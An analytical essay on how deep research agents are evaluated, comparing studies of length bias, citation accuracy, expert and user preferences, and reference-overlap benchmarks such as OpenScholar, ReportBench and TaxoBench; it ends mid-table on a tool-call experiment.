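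A fixed word limit, such as the 400 words allowed in the TREC track, controls length before judging. All agents get the same space, so padding replaces useful content. But a strict limit tests how well an agent condenses its findings, and the resulting reports may not resemble the ones its users normally get. Organisers also have to choose a limit that suits every question and decide whether to cut or reject reports that exceed it.

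Grading point by point removes the direct reward for looking thorough, although longer reports can still score higher by covering more points. Preparing the checkpoints also takes a lot of work. *RubricAtlas* derives 8,160 checkpoints from 3,079 expert reports to cover 99 types of financial report, or about 82 checkpoints per type. Judges also have to apply the checkpoints consistently, and the two in *RubricAtlas* gave the same verdict on 85% of them.

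## Whether experts and users prefer longer, more heavily cited answers

Evaluators usually test a language-model judge by how often it picks the same answer as a person. But if people favour extra text and links that don't help them, a judge can match their choices and still reward padding.

### OpenScholar against human experts

OpenScholar is a literature-synthesis agent that Asai and colleagues built and tested against human experts. It searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, and revises the draft after a language model suggests up to three improvements. One version runs on GPT-4o, and the other runs on a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task. They also tested GPT-4o alone, without access to papers.

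The human answers came from 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, physics and biomedicine. They wrote 108 questions in their own fields and answered them with citations, without using language models. Each answer took almost an hour.

Sixteen experts, including those 12, then compared the model answers with the human ones, and none judged a question they had written. They rated each answer for organization, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and chose the better one or declared a tie. One to three experts judged each pair, and they agreed with each other about 68% of the time.

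| Answers from | Average words | Papers cited | Won against human answer | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar on GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 281 | 3.8 | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | | | |

The two OpenScholar versions wrote answers 2.4 and 2.0 times as long as the experts' answers, and both won more often than they lost. GPT-4o alone wrote answers about as long as the experts' and lost most of its comparisons. This pattern could reflect a preference for longer answers or for answers based on real papers, which GPT-4o alone couldn't look up.

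Citation counts match the results less closely. OpenScholar-8B cited more than twice as many papers as the GPT-4o version but won far fewer comparisons. The two versions differ in much more than their citations, so the extra citations may still have had an effect, but they clearly weren't enough to make up for weaker writing.

The ratings are a better guide to what the experts liked. The figures below show how far each system's average rating was above or below the rating for the human answers, on a five-point scale.

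| Answers from | Organization | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar on GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenScholar-8B | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o alone | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The experts found OpenScholar-8B's answers less organized and less relevant than the human ones, but still preferred them more often than not. The answers' coverage seems to have outweighed both faults.

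The study's instructions may have encouraged this. On the coverage scale, an answer got only 3 out of 5 if more papers or discussion points would have improved it significantly, while a 5 was described as including important points that the question hadn't asked about. The score descriptions on the usefulness scale referred to the number of helpful papers, starting with "at least one" for a 2. Other parts of the instructions penalised repetition and digressions, but an expert who had just rated two answers on these scales had good reason to value breadth.

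These figures come from the November 2024 preprint. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February 2026 that *Nature* had accepted the study. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, the top win rate in the published version is still 70%, but the average lengths are 1,447 and 706 words for OpenScholar's answers and 424 for the human ones. The longer set averaged 3.4 times the human length, so the gap may have been larger than the preprint suggests.

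### Cutting the answers to human length

To check whether length explained their result, Asai and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to summarise OpenScholar's answers to 50 random questions in under 300 words. The summaries were about 333 words long, less than half the original length but still slightly longer than the preprint's average for human answers. Experts then judged them in the same way.

The experts preferred the short version to the human answer, or called a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers. Asai and colleagues conclude that OpenScholar's success is "not merely due to the increased length" of its answers.

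That conclusion is fair, and it rules out the simplest explanation, that experts just picked whichever answer looked longer. But with only 50 questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so shortening the answers could have lowered OpenScholar's result by ten points without the test detecting it. The 75% also combines wins and ties. If ties had risen from 7% to 20%, the win rate would have fallen from 70% to 55% with almost no change in the total.

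A bigger limitation is that each short answer was a summary of an answer of about 700 words, which OpenScholar had already researched, drafted and revised. GPT-4o could pick the best material and drop the rest. The experiment therefore tested only whether readers need to see the long version. An agent might still need to write one, because aiming for 300 words from the start could lead it to search less and find less.

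The experts also never compared the long and short versions of the same answer, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether the other 380 words were worth reading. The indirect evidence is mixed. The short answers scored 4.6 for coverage and the full-length ones 4.4, so cutting more than half of the text didn't make them seem less complete, though the short answers covered only a sample of the original questions. But the experts often commented that both the short answers and the human ones needed more detail.

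### The reasons experts gave

Experts could add an optional explanation of their choices. Asai and colleagues read a random sample of 59 explanations and noted which qualities the experts mentioned in each.

| Quality | Share of explanations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 29% | 17 |
| Relevance | 23% | 14 |
| Organization | 12% | 7 |
| Citations | 9% | 5 |

Coverage ranks first by only about three explanations. The percentages total 73%, so at least a quarter of the explanations mentioned none of the four. Because explanations were optional, the sample may also over-represent experts with strong opinions.

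The experts' comments show that they didn't treat length as good in itself. One complained that half of an answer compared two techniques when the question was about combining them, and another noted "lots of redundancy". But several criticised answers for being too short, and one credited an answer with covering more aspects of the topic despite its overlaps.

Few explanations mentioned citations, and those that did were mostly about the choice of papers. Experts said some cited papers were outdated or less relevant than better-known work. Checking whether each source supports its claim would miss this, because an outdated paper can fully support the claim.

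The experts also spent an average of only five minutes on each comparison, which left little time to check whether the cited papers supported the text. Reading a 716-word answer and a 290-word one takes about four minutes at 250 words a minute, leaving about one minute to rate them and check some 16 cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have judged the overall writing quality without carefully checking facts or citations.

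The results for GPT-4o on its own suggest that experts often didn't check the references. An automatic check found that only 0.8% of its citations supported their sentences, compared with 44% for the human answers, and in related tests most of the papers it cited didn't exist. Experts still preferred its answer in almost a third of comparisons. They may have noticed the bad references and preferred the answer anyway, but that seems less likely.

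### Do citation scores predict what experts prefer?

Hwang and colleagues tested how well each of the scores that ScholarQA-CS2 gives a report predicts which report an expert will prefer. They used the rankings from the main part of their study, in which five experts followed their own idea of quality. These rankings gave 600 paired judgements of reports from six systems.

The experts agreed with each other on only 55.0% of pairs, partly because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other had a preference. The researchers say that agreement rises to 82.9% when those cases get half credit. But even half credit for all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise it only to 77.5%, so the researchers must have changed something else too.

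The next table shows how often each score matched an expert's verdict, whether a winner or a tie. The researchers counted very close scores as ties, so that the benchmark produced about as many ties as the experts did.

| ScholarQA-CS2 score | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Coverage | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
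| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Answer relevance | 34.5% | 35.2% |

Because there are three possible outcomes, guessing would match the experts between a third and half of the time, unless ties are very common. Answer relevance does no better than that, but the overall score does, and it matches an expert almost as often as another expert does.

Citation precision and recall are weak predictors of expert preference across all pairs. They improve by about 17 points on pairs where the experts agreed, and there they predict better than coverage does. So when one report was clearly better, it often had better citations too. This doesn't show that the experts preferred it for its citations, because the systems that wrote the best reports may also have supplied the best evidence.

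The results also depend on whether the benchmark is ranking systems or individual reports. Hwang and colleagues ranked the six systems by average score and compared that order with the experts' order. They then repeated the comparison for individual reports. Both times they measured agreement with Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Comparison | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
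|---|---|---|
| Ranking the six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking the systems without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Ranking single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Average scores are more reliable than scores for individual reports because the errors partly cancel out. ScholarQA-CS2 can therefore be a reasonable guide to which product is better on average, but a poor one for choosing between two reports for a particular reader.

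Elicit, a commercial research assistant, has a large effect on these numbers. The benchmark ranked it second, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their own reformatting made Elicit's reports harder to follow. That is a reasonable explanation, but they looked for it after seeing the results. Six systems also give only 15 pairs to rank, so the perfect score when Elicit is excluded deserves little weight.

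Agreement with experts also depends heavily on which systems an evaluator includes. When Hwang and colleagues kept only their best and worst systems, the overall score matched the experts on 83.7% of pairs, but this fell to 44.6% when they kept the three best. A benchmark can therefore show high agreement because its systems are easy to tell apart. The lower figure is more relevant to anyone choosing between leading agents.

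### Experts' idea of coverage and their preferences

OpenScholar's evaluators named coverage more often than anything else, but ScholarQA-CS2's coverage score predicts preferences only moderately, possibly because it does not measure what experts mean by coverage. Hwang and colleagues tested this by having experts rate each report's coverage, relevance and citations separately before ranking the reports. The reports answered 20 benchmark questions close to the experts' fields and 25 questions the experts wrote themselves.

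The coverage score matched the experts' own coverage ratings on 58% to 60% of pairs, but their overall preferences on only 25%. So the score measures something like what experts call coverage, but experts often didn't prefer the report with more of it. The two samples were small, at 60 and 75 pairs, but gave the same result.

The two studies' results may differ because they compared different kinds of answers. In the OpenScholar study, one answer was often twice as long as the other, and a reader could easily see that the shorter one left things out. Hwang and colleagues compared long reports with each other. Once every report covers the main points, extra coverage may matter less than clear writing or good sources.

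Experts also disagreed about what matters. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on relevance and on whether the claims were fully supported. The instructions told experts to use their own preferences, so these differences aren't mistakes, but they mean a single weighting of coverage, citations and relevance can't suit every expert. An average over five experts also depends a lot on which experts are chosen.

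### What happens when experts check the citations

A judge can assess citations correctly even if its scores don't predict which report people prefer. To test whether the citation scores were correct, Hwang and colleagues recruited 15 researchers in AI and language processing and showed them 80 claims from the reports, with the excerpts that the systems had supplied as evidence. The researchers decided whether the excerpts fully supported each claim and whether each citation was relevant to it.

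The researchers agreed with the language-model judge on 75% of decisions about citations, which determine precision, and on 69% of decisions about full support, which determine recall. Without claims from Elicit, which many of the researchers found confusing, agreement rose to 81% on citations and 75% on full support.

The judge and the researchers agreed on 69% of the 80 claims, which leaves about 25 disagreements. In 85% of those, the judge rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. The judge was therefore more lenient on about 21 claims and stricter on about four, so its ratings would put citation recall roughly 20 points higher than the researchers' would.

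A lenient judge distorts scores more than rankings. If it adds 20 points to every system's score, the order stays the same. But it may raise some systems' scores more than others, for instance if their claims go slightly beyond their sources, and 80 claims are too few to check this for each system.

The researchers in this test were much more demanding about citations than OpenScholar's evaluators seem to have been. The most likely reason is that the researchers saw one claim at a time, with the evidence next to it, and had nothing else to judge.

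### Votes from ordinary users

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of preferences from the general public. Between March and May 2025, visitors to the Chatbot Arena website could ask any question, get answers from two anonymous models with web search, and vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

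These answers were much shorter than deep research reports. They averaged 168 words for simple factual questions and 393 for questions that needed analysis, and typically had about six citations.

To find out what users rewarded, Miroyan and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the votes, similar to the length correction used for AlpacaEval. In simplified form:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β × (difference between the answers in some feature)

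Better models might also write longer answers, so the analysis accounts for each model's strength. The coefficient β then shows whether users still favour the longer or more heavily cited answer. The last column of the table converts β into the chance that an answer with one more unit of the feature beats an otherwise equal one. A unit is one step on a normalised scale rather than one word or link.

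| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Users preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. They favoured irrelevant citations almost exactly as much as supporting ones, and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on their preferences.

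Miroyan and colleagues got the last two rows by checking about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims paired with links, read the linked pages, and labelled each link as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers conclude that users may respond to the mere presence of citations.

That is the natural reading, but the result has some weaknesses. The researchers stress that their analysis is correlational. Longer answers have room for more links of every kind, and the researchers don't give figures for supporting and irrelevant citations with length held constant, so part of the effect could come from the text around the links. The labels are also coarse. There was no category for a page that supports half of a claim, and some of the "irrelevant" links went to pages on a related topic that didn't quite say what the answer claimed. A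 user could find such a page helpful.

Citation count also matters little compared with model quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited fewer sources than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet won 67% of its contests, compared with 50% for Flash. Models that reasoned before answering generally cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't, apparently because they filtered out weak ones, and they still did well.

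Users' preferences also varied with the type of question. Length affected preferences less than half as strongly for factual questions as it did overall. The number of citations had no significant effect for requests for practical guidance and had its largest effect for analytical questions. Analytical questions are the closest to what people ask deep research agents, but nobody has shown that the same preferences hold for reports of several thousand words.

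### Where experts and ordinary users differ

Experts and users both tend to prefer fuller answers, up to a point that depends on the question. A small study in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. Four researchers spent an hour on each of several tools, including the deep research agents from OpenAI and Google. For well-defined questions, they found the shorter answers from SciArena's own system about as good as the agents' longer reports, though the reports sometimes had more useful information for exploratory questions.

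Experts and users differ most clearly in the kinds of sources they prefer. Search Arena's users slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The four researchers in SciArena's study considered blogs and media articles less trustworthy, and OpenScholar's evaluators complained about unrepresentative papers. Experts know which sources in their field are good, so they can judge a reference list without opening the links. Most members of the public can't, so a large number of links may be the only sign of careful research they have.

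Experts may be no better than ordinary users at noticing unsupported claims when they simply pick the answer they prefer. OpenScholar's evaluators often chose answers with almost no valid citations, and in the 2023 audit of search engines, the product with the least reliable citations was rated most useful. Experts were strict when Hwang and colleagues showed them a claim next to its evidence. Ordinary users might also be strict if they compared an easy claim with its evidence, but Search Arena didn't include that task.

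Preference data from experts therefore has some of the same problems as votes from the public, and collecting more of it won't fix them. SciArena has gathered over 20,000 votes from researchers on cited answers to scientific questions, and the best language-model judge matches 65.1% of them. If researchers vote without opening the cited papers, a judge could match more of their votes without checking any citations.

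A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Evaluators could show readers two copies of the same report, one with ten extra citations to irrelevant pages, and ask which they prefer. Since the text would be identical, any preference for the copy with more citations would have to come from the citations. Running the experiment with both experts and ordinary users would show whether experts are less swayed by irrelevant citations. The existing studies can't show this because they compared different questions, systems and lengths.

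## Breadth against precision in literature reviews

Checking whether citations support an answer's claims can't detect a poor choice of papers, which was one of the complaints of OpenScholar's expert evaluators. Reference overlap measures that choice by comparing an agent's citations with the reference list of a review written by experts.

### Comparing two reference lists

Reference overlap uses the same three terms as citation scoring, with different meanings.

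- **Precision** = papers on both lists ÷ papers the agent cites
- **Recall** = papers on both lists ÷ papers the expert cites
- **F1** = 2 × papers on both lists ÷ (papers the agent cites + papers the expert cites)

An agent that describes every source correctly has a citation precision of 100%, but its reference-overlap precision is zero if the expert cited none of them.

Suppose an expert survey cites 100 papers. One agent cites 10 papers and another cites 100.

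| Papers the agent cites | On the expert's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 6% | 11% |
| 100 | 26 | 26% | 26% | 26% |

The short list's recall could not exceed 10% even if every paper on it were also on the expert's list. The long list scores much higher on F1, although about three quarters of its papers are not on the expert's list.

Under the F1 formula, adding a paper raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is greater than half the current score. For the short list, that threshold is about 5%, so the agent could improve its expected F1 by adding papers with only a 10% chance of matching.

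### ReportBench

*ReportBench* applies reference overlap to tasks built from published surveys. Its developers at ByteDance searched arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, for surveys and reviews submitted since 2020 and listed there as accepted by a journal or conference. They extracted the references each survey cites in its main text, and kept 678 surveys.

A language model then read each survey and wrote a request that the survey would answer. Some requests are one sentence, some are a paragraph, and some add constraints such as preferred journals. Each request has a cutoff date so that agents don't cite papers the survey could not have cited. Some models ignored the date and found the original survey, so the developers added an instruction not to cite it. The final benchmark has 100 requests, sampled to balance the subject areas.

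To grade a report, a program opens its links, and a language model picks out the scholarly articles and their titles. The program compares those titles with the survey's references. The table gives the results from July 2025, with F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

| System | References per report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 38.5% | 3.3% | 6.1% |
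| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| o3 with search | 12.3 | 29.9% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 6.7 | 33.7% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.5 | 23.7% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.3 | 26.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Multiplying precision by the number of references gives roughly 3.8 matches in an OpenAI report and 4.7 in a Gemini report, so Gemini's 22 or 23 extra references added about one match. The discussion in *ReportBench* once calls the references "cited statements", but the two agents wrote similar numbers of such statements, 96 for Gemini and 88 for OpenAI, and Gemini spread its statements over many more sources.

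Recall is very low for every system, largely because the surveys cite 153 papers on average, so a report with ten references can't reach even 7%. The developers treat recall as a secondary measure because many of a survey's references support overlapping statements, and an agent doesn't need to cite them all. That is reasonable for a short report, but it makes precision the main score, and an agent can raise its precision by citing only the papers most likely to be in the survey.

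The four models with search were limited to five tool calls per task, so their short lists don't show how much they could find with more calls.

### What ScholarStack's later citations added

The trade-off is easier to see in an agent that cites many more papers. *ScholarStack* (ScholarSeed AI Team, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba's DAMO Academy that converts papers into stored facts, categories and cross-paper summaries, then writes from those. In tests on 25 machine-learning tasks from ReportBench, the system searched for 100 relevant papers per task and cited nearly all of them. The comparison system, Claude Code's deep research function running on Opus 4.8, cited about 13.

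| Reference list | Papers per review | Matches per review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarStack, full list | 98 | 25.5 | 0.260 | 0.182 | 0.214 |
| Claude Code | 12–13 | 6.8 | 0.553 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| ScholarStack, first 13 papers | 13 | 7.8 | 0.603 | 0.056 | 0.103 |

On the full lists, ScholarStack had almost four times the recall of Claude Code but less than half the precision. To compare lists of similar length, the team sorted the papers ScholarStack had cited by the order in which its search had retrieved them and kept the first 13. They didn't use the experts' lists to choose the papers, and they didn't rewrite the review.

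The short list slightly beat Claude Code on all three measures, though its lead of five percentage points in precision could be due to chance, with about 300 citations on each side. ScholarStack's first results matched the experts' lists about as often as Claude Code's did, so a poor search doesn't explain ScholarStack's low precision.

After the first 13 citations, each review cited about 85 more papers. Roughly 18 of those (21%) were on the expert's list, compared with 60% of the first 13. The later citations more than tripled the number of expert papers found, but they also added about 67 papers per review that the expert hadn't cited.

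By F1, this is a clear improvement, because 21% is well above the threshold of about 5% at which another paper starts to raise the score. A doctoral student starting a thesis might also prefer the longer list, but someone who wants a quick overview may prefer the short one. At two minutes per abstract, checking 98 papers takes more than three hours, while checking 13 takes under half an hour. The experiment can't show how good a review based on only 13 papers would be, because the team cut the list after ScholarStack had written the full review.

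The same trade-off between breadth and precision appears within a single system's ranked list. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) built a search tool that reads a paper, looks for related work and follows the bibliographies of what it finds. They ranked the results for 250 computer science papers and compared them with each paper's own references. These are the figures for their most precise ranking method.

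| Results kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 51.9% |

Going from 20 results to 100 adds four or five matches, or about one for every 17 extra papers. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 11, or one for every 80. The tool can find half of the references, but a reader would have to look through 1,000 papers to get them.

### How much a model can use

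A broad search also gives the model more to read before it writes. Asai and colleagues used ScholarQA-CS to test the effect by giving several language models different numbers of passages, each a block of about 250 words from a paper.

Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model without special training for the task, answered more correctly with 10 passages than with 5. Beyond 10, both correctness and citation quality got worse, and citation F1 (based on support checks, not reference overlap) fell as low as 10 out of 100. Twenty passages come to about 5,000 words, well within the model's limit of about 128,000 tokens.

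The 8B model that Asai and colleagues trained for literature synthesis performed well with up to 20 passages. Its citation F1 declined somewhat but stayed around 40, as did that of the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The harm from extra passages therefore depends on the model as well as the material.

The passages were ranked by relevance, so each addition was probably less useful than the ones before it, and the test can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of worse text. The models also date from 2024, and current ones can handle far more. ScholarStack, for instance, ran on Qwen3.8-Max and wrote from about 100 papers per review, though it gave the model organised facts instead of raw passages. The limit of 10 passages is out of date, but it is still worth testing whether a model makes good use of everything its search finds.

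### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

An agent can find more of the experts' references than another and still score lower for report quality. *ScholarStack* includes published scores for some older agents on the same 25 tasks. GPT-Researcher found 72 of the experts' references in total, and LangChain's open-source agent found 13. But LangChain's reports scored 7.4 out of 10 for quality, while GPT-Researcher's scored 5.2.

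The choice of benchmark can also reverse a ranking. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper about training an open deep research agent, gives scores for two other systems, Ai2 ScholarQA (a literature-synthesis agent from the Allen Institute for AI) and OpenAI Deep Research.

| Benchmark | Ai2 ScholarQA | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2, overall score | 87.7 | 79.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench, report quality | 36.1 | 46.9 |

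Differences in scoring may be part of the explanation. Citations make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score but don't count towards report quality on DeepResearch Bench, so an agent with careful citations but limited breadth would do better on ScholarQA-CS2 than on DeepResearch Bench.

But the benchmarks differ in other ways that could matter as much. ScholarQA-CS2 consists of computer science questions, which suit an agent that answers from scientific papers. Even if it wrote well, an agent that searches only papers would struggle with some of the general requests in DeepResearch Bench, such as the one about insurance companies.

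Format could also affect scores. ScholarQA-CS2 gives half credit for a citation without a supporting quote, so an agent that never supplies quotes could lose up to 25 points overall, regardless of which sources it chooses. On DeepResearch Bench, a general web report is probably more similar to the Gemini reference report than an academic summary is.

The Allen Institute's agent may also benefit from being tested on the institute's own benchmark. Some systems gained an average of 2.5 points of coverage because their reports contributed to the benchmark's rubrics, but that adds only about 0.6 points to the overall score, far less than the 8.1-point gap. The agent could have a subtler advantage, because developers at the same institute may share an idea of what a good answer looks like.

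Grading the same reports with both methods would show how much of the reversal comes from the scoring and how much from the questions. Without that test, the two results mainly show that Ai2 ScholarQA works better for questions like those in ScholarQA-CS2, and OpenAI's agent works better for general requests.

### Finding the essential papers

A survey with 153 references includes many that a shorter report could omit. Two benchmarks therefore concentrate on smaller sets of papers.

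*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 highly cited surveys about language models and counts only the papers that the experts sorted into each survey's categories, an average of 53 per survey. In late 2025, seven agents received each survey's topic and had to find and organise papers. OpenAI's agent, running on o3, had the best recall at 20.9%, followed by Gemini at 15.2% and Grok at 12.8%. The other four had less than 7%.

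OpenAI's agent had a recall of only 3.3% on ReportBench. Its recall was higher on TaxoBench, but it may not have searched any better, because it listed 35 papers there instead of 10 and the expert lists were about a third as long. Both lengths affect recall, so recall figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer models with web search. The table shows these models alongside the two older agents whose list lengths the researchers report.

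| Agent | Papers listed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 35 | 29.3% | 20.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen Deep Research | 43 | 7.8% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 18.7% | 20.9% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94 | 13.7% | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 8.0% | 25.1% | 12.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol listed almost three times as many papers as OpenAI's older agent, but its recall was about three percentage points higher and its precision was half as high. A longer list doesn't always lower precision. Qwen's newer model listed four times as many papers as Qwen's older agent and had nearly six times the recall, with about the same precision.

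The old and new results aren't fully comparable. The older agents got the survey's exact title, and in 119 of 504 runs they found the survey itself, which could have given them its reference list. The newer models got a neutral description of the topic and an instruction not to copy existing surveys. In the older tests, a template error also labelled every topic in Gemini's instructions as part of "LLM alignment", so its score probably understates its ability. Three repeat runs of OpenAI's agent averaged 17.8%, a little below the headline figure.

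*DeepScholar-Bench* tests agents on writing the related-work section of a recent paper from the paper's abstract. Its main test set has 63 papers. A human-written section cites 23 sources on average, and a language model labels each source as either important or one that a writer could omit or replace. The reference coverage score is the share of the important sources that the agent cites.

Even with the replaceable papers removed, the agent with the highest coverage, OpenAI's, found only 18.7% of the important papers. A language-model judge gave its sources a slightly higher average relevance score than the human writers' sources, 0.63 against 0.59, but the agent's sources were much less widely cited.

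A report that misses those papers also tends to leave out essential facts. The developers' own agent, using a Claude model, included 31% of the essential facts from the human-written sections when it searched arXiv for itself, and 53% when the developers gave it the important sources. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the facts and the sources came from the same human text. Even with the sources, the agent missed nearly half of the facts, so better searching would solve only part of the problem.

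### Is an expert's list the right standard?

All these scores treat the expert's choice of papers as correct. Two experts writing about the same topic would cite different work, and an agent that made a different but equally good selection would lose points. *DeepScholar-Bench* acknowledges this and describes a human reference list as one reasonable set among many.

Sahu and colleagues go further and question how relevant the papers on human lists are. They had a language model grade the relevance of each work cited in their 250 papers from 0 to 5, using the full text of the citing paper and the title and abstract of the cited work. Only 51% of the human citations scored at least 3 (moderately relevant), compared with 86% and 88% for lists of the same length from the two best AI ranking methods.

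That gap depends heavily on the threshold. Another 38% of the human citations scored a 2, just below it. If a 2 were enough, about 90% of the human citations and at least 98% of the AI citations would pass, so the gap would shrink from at least 35 points to 10 or less.

The comparison also favours the AI methods because they ranked papers using the same information as the judge: the full paper and each candidate's title and abstract. People cite works for reasons that an abstract doesn't reveal. A paper on medical images may correctly cite Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, because the researchers used it, even though the Adam paper's abstract has nothing to do with medicine.

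Sahu and colleagues also found signs of favouritism in human citations. About 5.1% went to the authors' own work or that of a direct collaborator, compared with about 2% on the best AI lists. Favouritism can't explain the low relevance grades, because it concerns so few citations and the judge rated citations to close collaborators slightly higher than the rest.

One reply to the objection is to score only the essential papers. *DeepScholar-Bench* does this, using a language model to label which references are important. This works only if the labels are good. When doctoral students labelled more than 130 references, the model agreed with them on 66%, compared with about half expected from guessing. It labelled as important only about half of the references that the students considered important. The reference coverage score therefore excludes many papers that people in the field think a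 good review needs.

An imperfect list can still be used to rank agents if they are all scored against it and its flaws affect them equally. That is less likely when agents search different collections. Three of the agents in *TaxoBench* were instructed to cite only papers on arXiv, so they couldn't match any expert reference that wasn't there.

Sahu and colleagues recommend reporting overlap with human lists alongside a separate relevance score, because human lists include foundational works and tools that a relevance judge marks down, while the relevance score credits good papers that the expert overlooked. For ScholarStack, a relevance score would help show whether the 67 later papers per review that matched nothing were padding or useful work the expert had not selected.

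A more direct check would be to have two experts compile reference lists for the same topic and measure the overlap. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for the other half of their benchmark, which tests how well models sort a fixed set of papers into categories. On one standard measure of grouping, two human annotators agreed with each other 23%, while the models agreed with the published survey 36%. A model's shortfall on that measure is therefore weak evidence about its quality. On a measure that also covers how the categories fit together, the annotators scored 51% and the models 28%, which is better evidence of a weakness in the models.

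None of these benchmarks has a comparable human baseline for choosing papers. An agent that finds 25% of an expert's references is doing badly if a second expert would find 80% of them, but if the second expert would find only 40%, the agent is much closer to human performance than its score makes it appear.

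## What a supported citation leaves unchecked

An agent can cite the papers an expert would choose and still misreport what they say. A citation check should catch this, but some evaluators accept a relevant title as evidence. Even a strict check compares a claim only with the page it cites, so it can't show whether the page is right, whether uncited claims are true, or which part of the agent caused a mistake.

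### Relevant pages that don't back the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often a citation passes an easy check but fails a strict one. They gave 14 language models a web search tool and had them write cited reports, using 130 queries from DeepResearch Bench and another benchmark. A program matched the sentences in each report with their links, and every match went through three yes-or-no tests:

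- Link works: the page loads.
- Relevant content: the page is about the same topic as the claim.
- Fact check: the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim.

A claim fails the fact check if the cited page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. Despite its name, the check measures whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

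| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
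| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an average of 98% of links worked and 89% of pages were relevant, but only 55% of claims passed the fact check. The other three models produced a cited report for at most 40% of the queries, so their figures come from far fewer reports.

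The fact-check scores may be too low. When a passage has one citation at the end, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, even those the writer may have based on something else. The judge also checks each source alone, so a claim that needs two sources can fail twice. The relevance judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact-check judge had the same limit, it would have missed any support further down. But these problems affect all the models, so they can't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5 Mini.

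Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: fact check | Claude Opus 4.6: relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
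| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
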